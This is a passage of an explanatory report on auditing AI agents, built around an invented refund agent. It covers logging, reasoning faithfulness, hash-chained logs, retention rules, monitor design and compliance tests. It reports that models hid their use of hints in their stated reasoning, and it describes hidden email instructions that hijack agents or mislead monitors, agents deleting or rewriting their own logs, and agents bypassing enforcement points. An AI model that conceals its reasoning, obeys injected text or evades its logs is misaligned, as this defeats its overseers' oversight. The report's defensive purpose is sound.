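| Photo fingerprint | Is this the photo the employee saw? |
| Policy and set-up versions | Did the fault begin with last week's update? |
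| Rule and its version | Why did this refund go to a person when a similar one did not? |
| Approver | Whose judgement was this, and what other refunds did they approve? |
| Copy of the approval screen | Did the employee overlook a warning, or was there none? |
| Time the request was opened | Did the employee take three minutes, or did the request sit unread for seventeen? |

The copy of the approval screen is the easiest item to forget. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved harmful requests far more often when they saw only a short description. If a log records who approved a request but not what they saw, it is easy to blame the reviewer for a mistake caused by a badly designed screen.

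Logging the opening time is similarly useful. The sofa request arrived at 10:14 and was answered at 10:31, but the employee didn't open it until 10:28, so the review took about three minutes. Without the opening time, the retailer couldn't identify careless reviewers from response times, which would mostly consist of waiting.

The authority and information fields also help after a mistake that affected many customers. Suppose release 31 of the agent misread the returns policy for two days. If every record includes the release number, staff can list the roughly 4,000 affected requests in one search. Searching by date would misidentify some requests if the update reached different copies of the agent at different times.

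### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and logging it can be very helpful for finding the cause of a fault. IMDA describes tests that Google and three Singapore government bodies ran on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one test, an agent helping people apply for social assistance was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details, but it included them in a significant number of cases. The logged reasoning showed that the agent sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it was given. The testers could then write more specific instructions for each problem, which they couldn't have done from the finished forms alone.

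However, IMDA warns that such reasoning may be unfaithful, citing Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint to the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the models gave some other justification.

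METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported a more encouraging result in August 2025. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used the hint. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to a new agent, but together they suggest that written reasoning is more informative about hard problems than easy ones. This is a problem for the retailer, because deciding on a refund is easy for a model, and it may not need the text it writes to reach its answer.

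Some model suppliers, including OpenAI, have returned only a summary of the reasoning to customers, so a deployer may be logging a model-written summary of the model's own account of how it reasoned.

On balance, the retailer should keep the model's reasoning for requests it may have to investigate. It should label this text something like "model's own account" and not put it in the field that records the reason for the decision. "Refunded because the leg was broken" is a fact about the decision only if an employee wrote it. People easily end up quoting a model's account as a cause, as they did when the Replit agent said it had panicked.

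The reasoning is most useful when software can compare it with the rest of the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If the refund agent writes "photo checked, matches a known fault" but the trace has no step in which it opened the photo, the retailer can tell that the statement is false without having to trust the model. This check works only if the log includes read-only calls, which a retailer might otherwise skip to save space.

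### How much personal data to record

The argument for logging everything is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. An attack may go unnoticed for weeks, and the only evidence may then be the text of an ordinary-looking email. Rerunning the task also may not reproduce what the model wrote.

Storage is a weak reason not to do this. If each of the agent's 8,000 daily calls produces a two-kilobyte record, the log grows by 16 megabytes a day. If each request takes five model replies, each based on 40 kilobytes of input, keeping the full text as well would add about 400 megabytes a day, 25 times as much. Most of that is repetition, because the model receives the earlier text again each time, but a home computer could still hold a year of it.

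Privacy is the stronger argument against keeping a full log. Customers write about illnesses, divorces and money troubles when they explain why they want a refund. The six agencies warn that agents gather prompts, company data and access keys in one place, which attracts attackers. A full log creates a second copy of that material, and more people may read it. An engineer without access to customer records could find all of them in the debugging log.

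EU data protection law, which applies to the retailer's European customers, gives it reasons to log both less and more. Personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, but companies must also be able to show that they comply, which is hard without records. Customers may also be entitled to some of what the log contains. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a Finnish bank that a customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data, though not normally which employees had looked. A retailer that gets such a request about its agent will need a record of the time and purpose of each lookup.

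The technical documents allow organisations to log less. In its draft, ISO/IEC allows organisations to limit the content of logs to avoid unnecessary personal data, and requires them to identify their privacy requirements. NIST has another optional extension, AU-3(3), under which an organisation limits personal data in audit records to elements it has identified in a privacy risk assessment. IMDA suggests filtering sensitive data at the connection between agent and tools, where a deployer can also log all their exchanges.

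In most cases the retailer can answer the four questions with references instead of copies. The refund record above has a customer number, an order number and four digits of a card, but no name, address or text from the email. An investigator with the right permissions can look those up, and a thief who steals only the log learns much less. OpenTelemetry's conventions also let an application record no content, record it in the trace, or store it elsewhere and record a reference.

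A log entry that only refers to other data becomes unreliable when that data changes or disappears. If the order record showed $620 in March and someone corrects it to $260 in April, a log entry containing only the order number would make a correct refund look like an error. The log entry should therefore copy the few values the decision depended on, such as the price, and use fingerprints for larger items. A fingerprint can't restore a deleted photo, so the retailer must also ensure that its system for deleting old emails keeps evidence for claims still in dispute.

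The retailer should decide separately how long to keep the full text of requests. It would do better to keep the text of every request briefly, in a separate store that few people can open, and then delete all but the refunds above $500, a random 2% of the rest, and anything that a trigger, a reviewer or a complaint has flagged. The large refunds and the random sample come to about 70 of the 2,000 requests a day. If the retailer kept only those from the start, it would probably miss a clever attack, which looks ordinary and would likely fall in the other 98%.

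Access keys and passwords don't belong in any of these stores. An investigator needs only an identifier to know which credential the agent used. If the log held the credential itself, anyone who could read the refund records could use it to issue refunds.

Employees have privacy interests as well. Employee 204's name, decisions and response times are personal data, but the retailer needs them to check that review works. It doesn't need a recording of the employee's screen or keystrokes, which would be more intrusive and wouldn't reliably show whether the employee was paying attention.

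## Protecting, keeping and reviewing the logs

The record of the sofa refund is good evidence only if nobody, including the agent, has changed it. An attacker who takes over the refund agent can use every permission it has, so if the agent can edit the log, the attacker can issue refunds and then delete the entries for them. An agent can also destroy its record by accident. If someone tells it to free up disk space, it may delete the largest old files, which are often logs.

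### Keeping the agent away from its own record

In the firewall-log scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider tells a patching agent to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. Firewall logs record connections into and out of a network, so they may hold the only trace of data the insider sent out. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group and presumably couldn't have deleted the logs directly, but the agent can, and nothing checks whether the insider is entitled to make the request.

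The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have "no write access to logs", and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Removing write access is the stronger safeguard because it works regardless of what instructions the agent receives. Approval depends on the reviewer, who may mistake a request to "clean up" logs for routine housekeeping. The reviewer needs to see who made the request and which records would be deleted, and shouldn't be someone whose own actions are recorded in them.

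Someone may occasionally have a good reason to delete a log entry, such as a password recorded by mistake, but the refund agent never does. The retailer's enforcement point can therefore refuse all the agent's calls to delete entries and alert security staff. The agent shouldn't be able to add entries either, because an attacker could then use it to forge an approval or hide a real entry among thousands of false ones.

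Australia's addendum for government agencies is less strict. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor* page suggests closely monitoring any agent that isn't allowed to delete audit logs, to make sure it keeps to its permissions. Monitoring is a useful check on a technical restriction but a poor replacement for one, because an alert after a deletion doesn't restore the evidence.

IMDA calls for "log immutability", meaning nobody can delete the record of an agent's failures and problematic runs. Problems often emerge only weeks after a run, so in practice the protection has to cover every record from the start.

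NIST's control AU-9 is more complete. It requires an organisation to protect its audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named people when it detects any of these. The tools matter because an agent that can't alter the log might still be able to switch logging off. The retailer should therefore log changes to the logging settings too. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, from the technical standard that the addendum extends, similarly suggests recording who modified a system, on what authority and why.

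AU-9 also has optional extensions, including write-once media, storage on a separate system, cryptographic protection, and two-person approval for deletions. NIST's moderate baseline includes only one extension, which lets only a small group of privileged users manage logging. The high baseline adds separate storage and cryptographic protection. A company can therefore meet the moderate baseline, which NIST plans to assume for its AI overlays, and still have a log that its administrators could rewrite without anyone noticing.

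### Append-only storage

An append-only store accepts new records but refuses to change or delete existing ones. The invented retailer could set one up like this:

1. Put the log in a separate account, with different administrators from the people who run the agent.
2. Give the enforcement point a credential that can add records and do nothing else.
3. Lock each record until a set date.
4. Give investigators and review software permission to read, but not to write.

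The strength of the lock varies. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, has one mode in which specially authorised staff can lift the lock early, and another in which nobody can, not even the account's owner. The stricter mode protects the log from a dishonest administrator, but if the retailer accidentally logs a customer's medical history, it can't delete that information until the lock expires. This is another reason to keep the text of emails out of the main log and store only references to the text there.

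Terminal 3 checks its payroll agent's actions in protected hardware and records each step in what IMDA describes as an immutable, cryptographically verifiable ledger. The ledger includes blocked actions, so an investigator can see what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. IMDA's account calls the audit trail "tamper-proof", but cryptography alone can reveal tampering and can't prevent it.

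### A hash chain with three records

A hash is a short code that serves as a fingerprint, like the one for the photo in the sofa record. In a hash chain, software computes each record's hash from the record itself and the previous record's hash, so a change to one record affects every later hash.

Real codes are too long to work out by hand, so this example of the chain uses three-digit codes, starting with 100. The code for each refund is the last three digits of three times the previous code plus the refund in dollars.

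| Record | Refund | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | 100 × 3 + 38 = 338 | 338 |
| 2 | $620 | 338 × 3 + 620 = 1,634 | 634 |
| 3 | $45 | 634 × 3 + 45 = 1,947 | 947 |

Suppose someone with access to the log wants the $620 refund to look like $62:

1. They change the amount. Record 2's code should now be 076 (338 × 3 + 62 = 1,076), but the log still has 634. Anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch.
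2. They replace 634 with 076. Record 3's code should now be 273 (76 × 3 + 45), but the log still has 947.
3. They replace 947 with 273. The chain is consistent again, and repeating the calculation finds nothing wrong.
4. The retailer compares the chain with a checkpoint, a copy of the last code that it had already sent to its outside auditor. The auditor has 947 and the chain ends in 273, so someone has altered the log.

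Without the checkpoint, anyone who can write to the log can rebuild the whole chain. The checkpoint must be stored where neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change it. At 24,000 records a day, or about 17 a minute, a checkpoint every ten minutes leaves roughly 170 recent records that someone could rewrite unnoticed.

The toy code is too weak for real use because changing $620 to $1,620 gives 2,634, which ends in the same three digits. A real hash function such as SHA-256 uses every character of the record to produce a code of 64 characters. It is designed to make finding a different record with the same code infeasible.

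### What the chain can't prove

A chain that matches its checkpoint shows that the records are the ones the enforcement point originally wrote, in the same order, with none missing. It doesn't show that the records are true. The chain will preserve a false statement if an employee typed "sofa matches order" without opening the photo, or if the payment software reported a failed refund as successful.

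The chain also doesn't cover events that never reached the log. If the agent found a way to issue refunds without passing the enforcement point, the log would show no sign of tampering but would understate how much money had gone out. The chain can reveal tampering but can't restore the original entries, so the retailer also needs a second copy of the log.

If privacy law requires the retailer to erase a customer's email from a record, the chain breaks just as it would if someone had tampered with the record. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the email elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the record. For short items such as phone numbers, a plain fingerprint isn't enough, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match. To prevent this, the retailer can add a long random value to the number before computing the fingerprint, then delete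 both when the number has to be erased.

### How long to keep logs

Of the main documents, only the EU AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs. Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*) requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. Article 19 (reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act) sets the same minimum for providers.

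Six months is the minimum, so a deployer can't assume it is always enough. A rejected job applicant may take longer than that to suspect discrimination and bring a claim, and being able to answer such a claim is arguably part of a recruitment system's purpose. Other EU or national law can also change the period, particularly data protection law, which is named in Article 26 and could require some personal data to be deleted sooner.

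The deployer's duty covers only logs "under their control". If a vendor runs the agent on its own computers, the logs may be under the vendor's control, and the deployer could meet its legal duty while holding almost no logs. IMDA advises organisations that use outside agents to ask for logs of tool calls and access history. The contract should also state how long the vendor keeps the logs and how quickly it hands them over after an incident.

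The guidance on agents gives no comparable figure for how long to keep logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for comprehensive logs but don't specify a retention period. IMDA wants records of failures to be impossible to delete. Read literally, that means keeping them for ever, which would be hard to reconcile with most privacy laws. The addendum from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore can't impose a minimum period, because it supplements voluntary guidelines.

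Australia leaves retention periods to each government agency. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* page says that agencies "should" define retention periods for an agent's memory and capture everything they need for record keeping, including the prompts that agents write. Memory is separate from audit logs, so an agency that set a period only for memory would still have to choose one for its logs.

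The Digital Transformation Agency's instructions for shutting an agent down are riskier. Its *Decommission* page requires agencies to make sure that logs unique to an agent are "properly removed or repurposed". An agency that deleted the logs when it retired a faulty agent would destroy the evidence of the fault. The addendum's introduction says to make sure that logs are secure, which suggests that the drafters didn't intend agencies to lose this evidence. Agencies could satisfy both pages by moving the logs to an archive before shutdown.

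Financial regulators ask for much more. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep records of customers' orders and business communications for at least three years, and ledgers for at least six. Brokers must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The rule predates AI agents and sets its requirements by type of record. It covers an order that an agent places, but it is less clear whether it covers the searches that led to the order. The EU's AI Act defers to financial services law, so financial institutions keep their AI logs as part of the documentation that law already requires.

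| Source | Who it applies to | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Six months, or longer if the purpose requires it |
| Six-agency guide | Organisations that build or run agents | None given |
| IMDA | Organisations deploying agents | None given, but failures must stay undeletable |
| Australia's addendum | Government agencies | None given; each agency sets its own for agent memory |
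| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers | Three or six years, depending on the record |

None of these minimums applies to the refund agent. Keeping logs for six months would still be a reasonable starting point for the retailer, because customers usually have about four months to dispute a card payment. But six months is too short for a yearly audit. The log entry for the sofa refund on 5 March would expire in September, so an auditor who came in January could not check it. The retailer should therefore keep the records of payments and approvals for as long as it keeps its accounts.

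### What to shorten and what to keep whole

The refund agent makes 8,000 calls a day. If the enforcement point writes one record when it decides on a call, one just before carrying it out and one when the result arrives, it writes 24,000 records a day. At four kilobytes each, which leaves room for the hash and all the authority and version fields, they take up 96 megabytes.

Many logging tools can also attach the model's full context, which is all the text it was processing at that moment, and this could bring each record to 100 kilobytes. The table compares the options over 183 days, or about six months.

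| What the retailer keeps | Per day | Over 183 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short records only | 96 MB | 17.6 GB |
| Full context in every record | 2.4 GB | 439 GB |
| Short records, plus the full text once per model reply | About 500 MB | About 91 GB |
| Short records, with full text for 30 days and then only for selected requests | Varies | About 32 GB |

At two cents per gigabyte a month, even 439 GB of logs would cost only about $9 a month to store. The stronger objections to keeping that much are the amount of personal data it contains and the difficulty of finding anything in it. IMDA notes that agents work at machine speed and produce so many records that organisations struggle to extract useful information from them.

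Most of the 439 GB is repetition, since all the records from one step would contain the same text. The retailer can save space without losing information by storing that text once and referring to it by its fingerprint, storing each version of the returns policy once, and using ordinary file compression.

Cutting off long texts is a much worse way to save space. If the log keeps only the first 1,000 characters of each email, an attacker who puts the hidden instruction at the end of a long email leaves no evidence of it in the log. Summaries written by a language model have a similar weakness, because the hidden instruction could influence the summary.

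Log entries for payments, approvals, refusals and changes to permissions or settings should stay complete. Entries for order lookups can be shorter, perhaps one line each with the time, the order and the email that prompted the lookup. The retailer should still keep an entry for every lookup, because stolen data leaves no other trace.

The last row of the table follows this approach and assumes that after 30 days the retailer keeps the full text only for large refunds, the random sample and flagged cases, which total about 70 requests a day. Thirty days is a guess at how long most customers take to complain. If they take longer, the retailer should extend the period.

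### Four ways to review a log

A protected log can still be useless if nobody reads it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend combining human review with automated analysis. IMDA lists fixed thresholds, anomaly detection, agents that monitor other agents, and human review. Each method tends to miss different problems.

| Method | What it catches well | What it typically misses |
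|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | Loops, repeated failures, forbidden calls | Slow attacks that stay under the limit |
| Anomaly detection | Sudden changes that nobody wrote a rule for | Abuse that resembles normal work, or that began before the software learned what normal was |
| Agents monitoring agents | Contradictions between texts and actions | Faults that both models share; anything an attacker's text persuades the monitor to ignore |
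| Human sampling | Common errors that need judgement | Rare events |

Fixed thresholds take few resources to run and are easy to explain to an auditor, but an attacker can find the limit by trial and error and stay under it.

Anomaly detection has trouble with rare events because false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose two of the 2,000 daily requests are fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of fraudulent requests and only 1% of honest ones. It would flag about 22 requests a day, on average fewer than two of them fraudulent. An employee has time to check all 22, which takes just over an hour, but may stop looking closely after a few weeks of mostly innocent cases.

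Unlike the other automated methods, a monitoring agent can read the complaint, the agent's explanation and the list of calls and notice that they are inconsistent. But the log contains text from customers, so an instruction hidden in an email also reaches the monitor. The monitor should run on a different model and have permission only to read the log and raise an alert. Fixed rules should keep running alongside it, so that their alerts still go out if a hidden instruction misleads the monitor.

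Manually reviewing a random sample of requests catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If an employee spends two hours a day reviewing 40 random requests, and a fault affects 5% of all requests, there is an 87% chance that the day's sample includes at least one faulty request. If only two requests in 2,000 are faulty, the chance falls to 4%, and the employee may still not recognise the problem. The agencies suggest giving priority to high-risk incidents, including cases where a safeguard triggered or a reviewer refused an action. This makes better use of the employee's time, as long as some of the sample stays random so that someone also checks cases that every safeguard let through.

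The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to make sure audits are independent and free of conflicts of interest. At the retailer, employee 204 shouldn't audit the refunds they approved. In a small company, an accountant from outside the refund team could do the audit.

### Attacks under a valid identity

In the agencies' example of a compromised procurement agent, the audit logs looked legitimate because every action appeared under a trusted agent's name. This can happen even when a log is perfectly protected, because an entry identifies the credential but not whoever used it. The agencies say attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them badly.

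Suppose an intruder steals the credential that the refund agent uses to identify itself to the enforcement point. The intruder looks up 100 extra orders a day to collect names and addresses, but issues no refunds. Each record shows the refund agent using a permitted tool under a valid rule. Daily lookups rise from 2,000 to 2,100, which could easily be normal variation. After 183 days the intruder has copied the details of 18,300 orders.

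None of the four review methods is likely to catch this. About four extra lookups an hour won't cross a sensible threshold. The agencies warn that anomaly detection may be ineffective against a false identity until something else confirms that there is a problem. A monitoring agent would find no contradiction in a lookup that has no text attached. An employee who samples customer requests will never see the extra lookups, because no customer made a request. (Sampling from the log itself would at least make it possible to find one.)

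The retailer has a better chance if it compares the log with records that don't depend on the stolen credential. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other. For the refund agent, software could run these comparisons every night:

- **Mail system:** does the email named in each lookup exist, and did it come from the customer whose order the agent opened?
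- **Model supplier's usage records:** did the model produce a reply just before each call?
- **Order database:** does its own count of lookups match the enforcement point's?
- **Bank statement:** do the refunds add up to the total in the log?

The mail system or the model supplier's records would probably expose the intruder on the first night, because 100 lookups would have no genuine email or model reply behind them. The order database and the bank statement would instead reveal an agent or a thief bypassing the enforcement point.

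Better credentials would make the theft harder. The agencies recommend separate keys for each agent, a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call, and proof that the agent is running unmodified code. An intruder with a copied password and a home-made program would fail the code check. However, an order lookup may not count as a privileged call, in which case it would not require the proof of identity.

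If the attacker instead misleads the real agent with a hidden instruction, all these checks can pass, because the email exists, the model did reply, and the code is unmodified. The remaining clue is in the details of the trace, where software can search for mismatches such as an agent opening one customer's order while answering another customer's email. If a real customer lies about a sofa that did arrive, the agent's behaviour shows nothing unusual, and the retailer would have to look for the fraud in its returns and the customer's earlier claims.

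## Checking a deployment against the guidance

An assessor can't test most of the guidance as written. For example, a deployment can't pass or fail "Maintain comprehensive logs" until someone defines "comprehensive". The assessor therefore first has to rewrite each demand as a statement that a test could prove false.

### From a demand to a test

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs. For the invented refund agent, an assessor could check this in four steps:

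1. **Write a testable statement.** "Nobody using the refund agent's credentials can add, change or delete a log record."
2. **Name the evidence.** The assessor needs the log store's permission settings and the error messages from refused attempts. A policy that forbids agents to edit logs shows only what the retailer intended.
3. **Run the test.** The assessor signs in with the agent's credentials and tries all three actions.
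4. **Record the gap.** If the store refuses changes and deletions but accepts a new record, the assessor writes that down, with the date, the agent's release number and the name of the person who has to fix it.

The assessor should set the pass mark before running the test. Otherwise, they may be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever the agent did was good enough.

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company described in IMDA's framework, wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal information to employees who had no right to see it. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested this with seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Its testers approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several turns, for example by using a property account to ask about a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those an authorised account received. They also showed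 the agent partly correct versions of its instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. IMDA's account doesn't give the results, but the comparison with an authorised account is worth copying because it helps testers recognise a leak that the agent has worded differently.

Checking a statement about a fixed rule in the enforcement point usually takes only one test for each branch. For anything the model decides, IMDA recommends repeated tests, including some with small changes to the input. For example, an assessor would need about 300 test runs without a split to be 95% confident that the agent splits a $620 refund into two smaller ones less than 1% of the time.

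### A pass mark for "comprehensive logs"

For the invented retailer, the finished test might look like this:

```
DEMAND      "Maintain comprehensive logs"
            (six-agency guide, 1 May 2026)

The statement to check is that, for any refund in the last 90 days, an outsider can learn from the log what happened, on whose authority, on what information, and who or what approved it.

EVIDENCE    Log records, compared with the bank statement

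TEST        Pick 60 refunds at random from the bank statement
            and answer the four questions for each.

PASS MARK   All four answers for all 60 refunds

RESULT      60 records found, 57 complete: FAIL

GAP         In three cases a sub-agent's steps carry a new
            trace number, so nobody can link them to the refund.
```

The sample has to come from the bank statement because a sample drawn from the log can't include a refund missing from the log.

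Very little of this test comes from the guide. The agencies say elsewhere that logs should cover the tools an agent used, the results and the information it retrieved, which supports part of the statement. The assessor chose the 90 days, the 60 refunds and the requirement that every record be complete. Another assessor might have required only 95% of the records to be complete, and the same log would have passed with 57 out of 60.

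The sample size is just as much a matter of choice. If all 60 records had been complete, the assessor could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of refunds had faulty records. But the agent handles 180,000 requests in 90 days, so if each one ended in a refund, almost 9,000 records could still be faulty. Checking 300 refunds would lower that to about 1,800. At five minutes each, it would also take 25 hours instead of five. (Software can match every refund on the bank statement to a log record, so only the contents need sampling.)

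An assessor should report the pass mark and the underlying count along with the verdict. A reader can apply a different pass mark to "57 of 60 refunds fully traceable", but can't do so with only "Meets the six-agency guide on logging".

### One refund agent, four verdicts

Suppose the assessor examines this version of the invented agent:

- An employee approves refunds above $500. The agent does everything else without approval, including deleting customer records.
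- A stop button ends the agent's main process. Its credentials stay valid, and a sub-agent that is already running carries on.
- The retailer keeps logs for 90 days. The agent can't edit them, but the retailer's administrators can.

OWASP lists risks, not requirements, so its column shows whether each risk is still open. The last column would apply if the agent were high-risk under the EU AI Act, which it isn't.

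| Control | Six-agency guide | IMDA | OWASP | EU AI Act, if high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above $500 | Not met: the agent can delete records alone | Partly met: the payment limit fits, but deletions have no checkpoint | Risk open: the agent has a deletion tool it doesn't need | Undecided: depends on whether staff can override the agent's other decisions |
| Stop button | Partly met: staff can interrupt the agent, but its credentials outlast the task | Partly met: the agent goes offline, but it can still do damage | Risk open: the credentials still work | Probably not met: a sub-agent can keep paying |
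| Logs | Partly met: the agent has no write access, but the retailer hasn't shown that a person approves deletions; completeness depends on the assessor's mark | Not met, read literally: records of failures disappear after 90 days | Risk reduced: the agent can't hide its actions, but an administrator could | Not met: the minimum is six months |

**Approval.** The agencies say that deleting critical records needs a person's approval, so the $500 limit isn't enough for this version to pass. IMDA also lists permanent deletion, but only as something checkpoints "can include". Its example of an agent that needs approval only at critical steps mentions deleting a database, which is far more drastic than deleting one customer's record. A lenient assessor could therefore pass the agent. Under OWASP's principle of least agency, the retailer should have removed the deletion tool before deciding who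 approves its use.

The result for the AI Act is undecided because Article 14 doesn't set approval limits for payments. If the agent decided who could pay in instalments, the worst mistake might be a wrongful refusal, which a payment limit would not catch. The assessor would then have to check whether staff can find and reverse refusals.

OWASP's guidance on stop buttons is the clearest because its containment measures for rogue agents pair kill switches with credential revocation. The agencies recommend separately that people be able to interrupt a task and, in an appendix, that long-lived secrets be replaced with credentials "that expire when the job is complete". An assessor who read only the agencies' passages on human control would probably pass a stop button that doesn't revoke credentials.

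IMDA asks for ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline "and limit their potential scope of impact". The button takes the agent offline but doesn't limit its potential impact, since anyone who has copied the credentials can still use them. Under the AI Act, the system has to come to a halt in a safe state, which it hasn't done if a sub-agent is still sending refunds. If no sub-agent is running, the button might satisfy Article 14 even though the credentials still work. The credentials could still count against the system under Article 15, which covers cyber security.

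**Logs.** The retailer's agents have no write access to logs, as the agencies recommend. The agencies also want any request to delete logs held until a person approves it, and the assessor would still have to check whether the retailer does this. The agencies don't set a retention period, so the retailer's 90-day limit doesn't conflict with their guidance. IMDA wants nobody to be able to delete records of failures, but the retailer's logs are deleted automatically after 90 days. The AI Act sets the only numerical minimum in the table, and the retailer falls about three months short of it. At 96 megabytes a day, keeping short records for another 93 days would take about nine gigabytes and cost roughly 18 cents a month at the storage price used earlier.

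The assessor shouldn't add the verdicts up into a score, because a well-protected log doesn't make up for a stop button that leaves payment credentials working. The retailer could close most of the gaps by removing the deletion tool, making the stop button halt sub-agents and revoke credentials, and keeping the logs longer.

### Agents bought from a supplier

If the retailer bought its agent, it can't run some of these tests alone. IMDA counts an outside provider as a factor that makes problems more likely, because the deployer may see and control less. Several companies may be involved in one product, including the model developer, the platform provider, the tool makers and the application developer. The retailer may have a contract with only the application developer.

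IMDA advises deployers to state clearly in the contract who is responsible for what, particularly for security, performance and data protection, and to require suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data. It also advises them to "request and evaluate" technical features such as access keys with a limited scope, a separate identity token for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access history. Evaluation is important because a supplier can answer "yes" to a question about its stop button without ever having tested it.

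The retailer can provide some controls itself, but others depend on the supplier's own computers and software.

| Control | What the retailer can do alone | What only the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Hold large refunds in its own payment software | Hold actions that take place inside the supplier's product |
| Stop | Block payments and revoke credentials it issued | End the agent and its sub-agents, turn off restarts, revoke credentials the supplier issued |
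| Logs | Record calls that reach the retailer's systems | Record what the model received and wrote, which model it was, and any instructions the supplier added |
| Changes | Repeat its tests | Give notice before changing the model or the tools |

The last row is easy to overlook. At PwC Singapore, another company in IMDA's framework, the team that built an agent for drafting internal reports also watches for model changes and manages the updates. A retailer that buys an agent has no such team, so the contract should require notice of model changes.

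If a supplier doesn't offer a feature, IMDA suggests looking for another product, building the feature in-house, or limiting what the agent does, for example by restricting its access to sensitive data. The best option depends on which control is missing. A supplier that can't end sub-agents quickly is tolerable if every payment passes through the retailer's own enforcement point, because the retailer can refuse the calls there. A supplier that won't show what the model received is a bigger problem, because nobody could find the email that caused a hijacking. In that case, the retailer could let the agent draft replies but not issue refunds. If the product pays customers from the supplier's own account, the retailer may have no way to stop the payments, so it should probably buy another product.

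### What the AI Agent Index found

Buyers can start with what suppliers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be publicly available, be able to do general-purpose work, and have either many users or a major developer. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, 12 are chat products and five are browser agents.

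Seven of the researchers filled in the entries from public documents, websites and demonstrations, with a cut-off of 31 December 2025, and at least one other person checked each entry. The researchers didn't test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but sent substantive comments on only four agents.

| Feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
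| No documented stop, although the agent acts autonomously | 4 |
| Developer tools that ask before sensitive operations, such as editing files or running commands | 3 |
| Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as payments | 4 |
| "Watch mode" for overseeing critical actions live | 5 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
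| Documented testing by an outside party | 3 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |

The four agents without a documented stop are Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. They may have one that the researchers couldn't find in public documents. A documented stop may also not work properly. For example, the invented retailer's button leaves credentials valid, but it would still count among the 20.

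Some enterprise platforms only let customers stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a retailer with three agents would have to halt all three to stop one. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically after some event, such as a refund agent triggered by incoming email, can run in the background without approval. For many enterprise platforms, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

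Staufer and colleagues warn that suppliers' safety documents can also give "false assurance" if they cover only the underlying model, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and planning. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers have disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 indexed agents with frontier levels of autonomy.

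The Index leaves out agents built for a single field, so it wouldn't cover a product sold only for handling refunds. It is also almost a year old. A buyer can use it to decide what to ask, but should get the answers from the supplier's current documentation and a live demonstration.

### How many organisations can stop or trace their agents

The surveys here all report what staff believe about their own organisations, and none tested the organisations' controls. Most come from companies that sell security products.

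The largest and most independent poll, with more than 3,400 responses, is by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, 56% said they didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* reports that among the 681 European respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% said half an hour or less.

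ISACA sells training and credentials in AI auditing, so it benefits from concern about the subject. Its question covered AI systems in general, including chatbots and forecasting software. An hour is also a generous limit for an agent that handles money. In that time, the hijacked refund agent would pay out $720,000 without a cap, or $24,000 with one.

A similar figure is also quoted, but it means something quite different. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling AI systems' access to data, reported that 60% of organisations can't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) is based on a survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries and eight regions. In the report's table, 60% is the share of organisations with "kill switch" listed as not in place. The table doesn't define a kill switch or specify what counts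 as quick termination.

More importantly, the 60% includes organisations that may have had no agent to stop. Every organisation in the survey had agents on its roadmap, but only 33% had or were planning agents that carry out whole workflows autonomously. Among organisations just starting with AI, 79% had no kill switch. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about companies that run agents. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* nevertheless sets it beside the six-agency guide to argue that most companies fall short, and then recommends Kiteworks' products.

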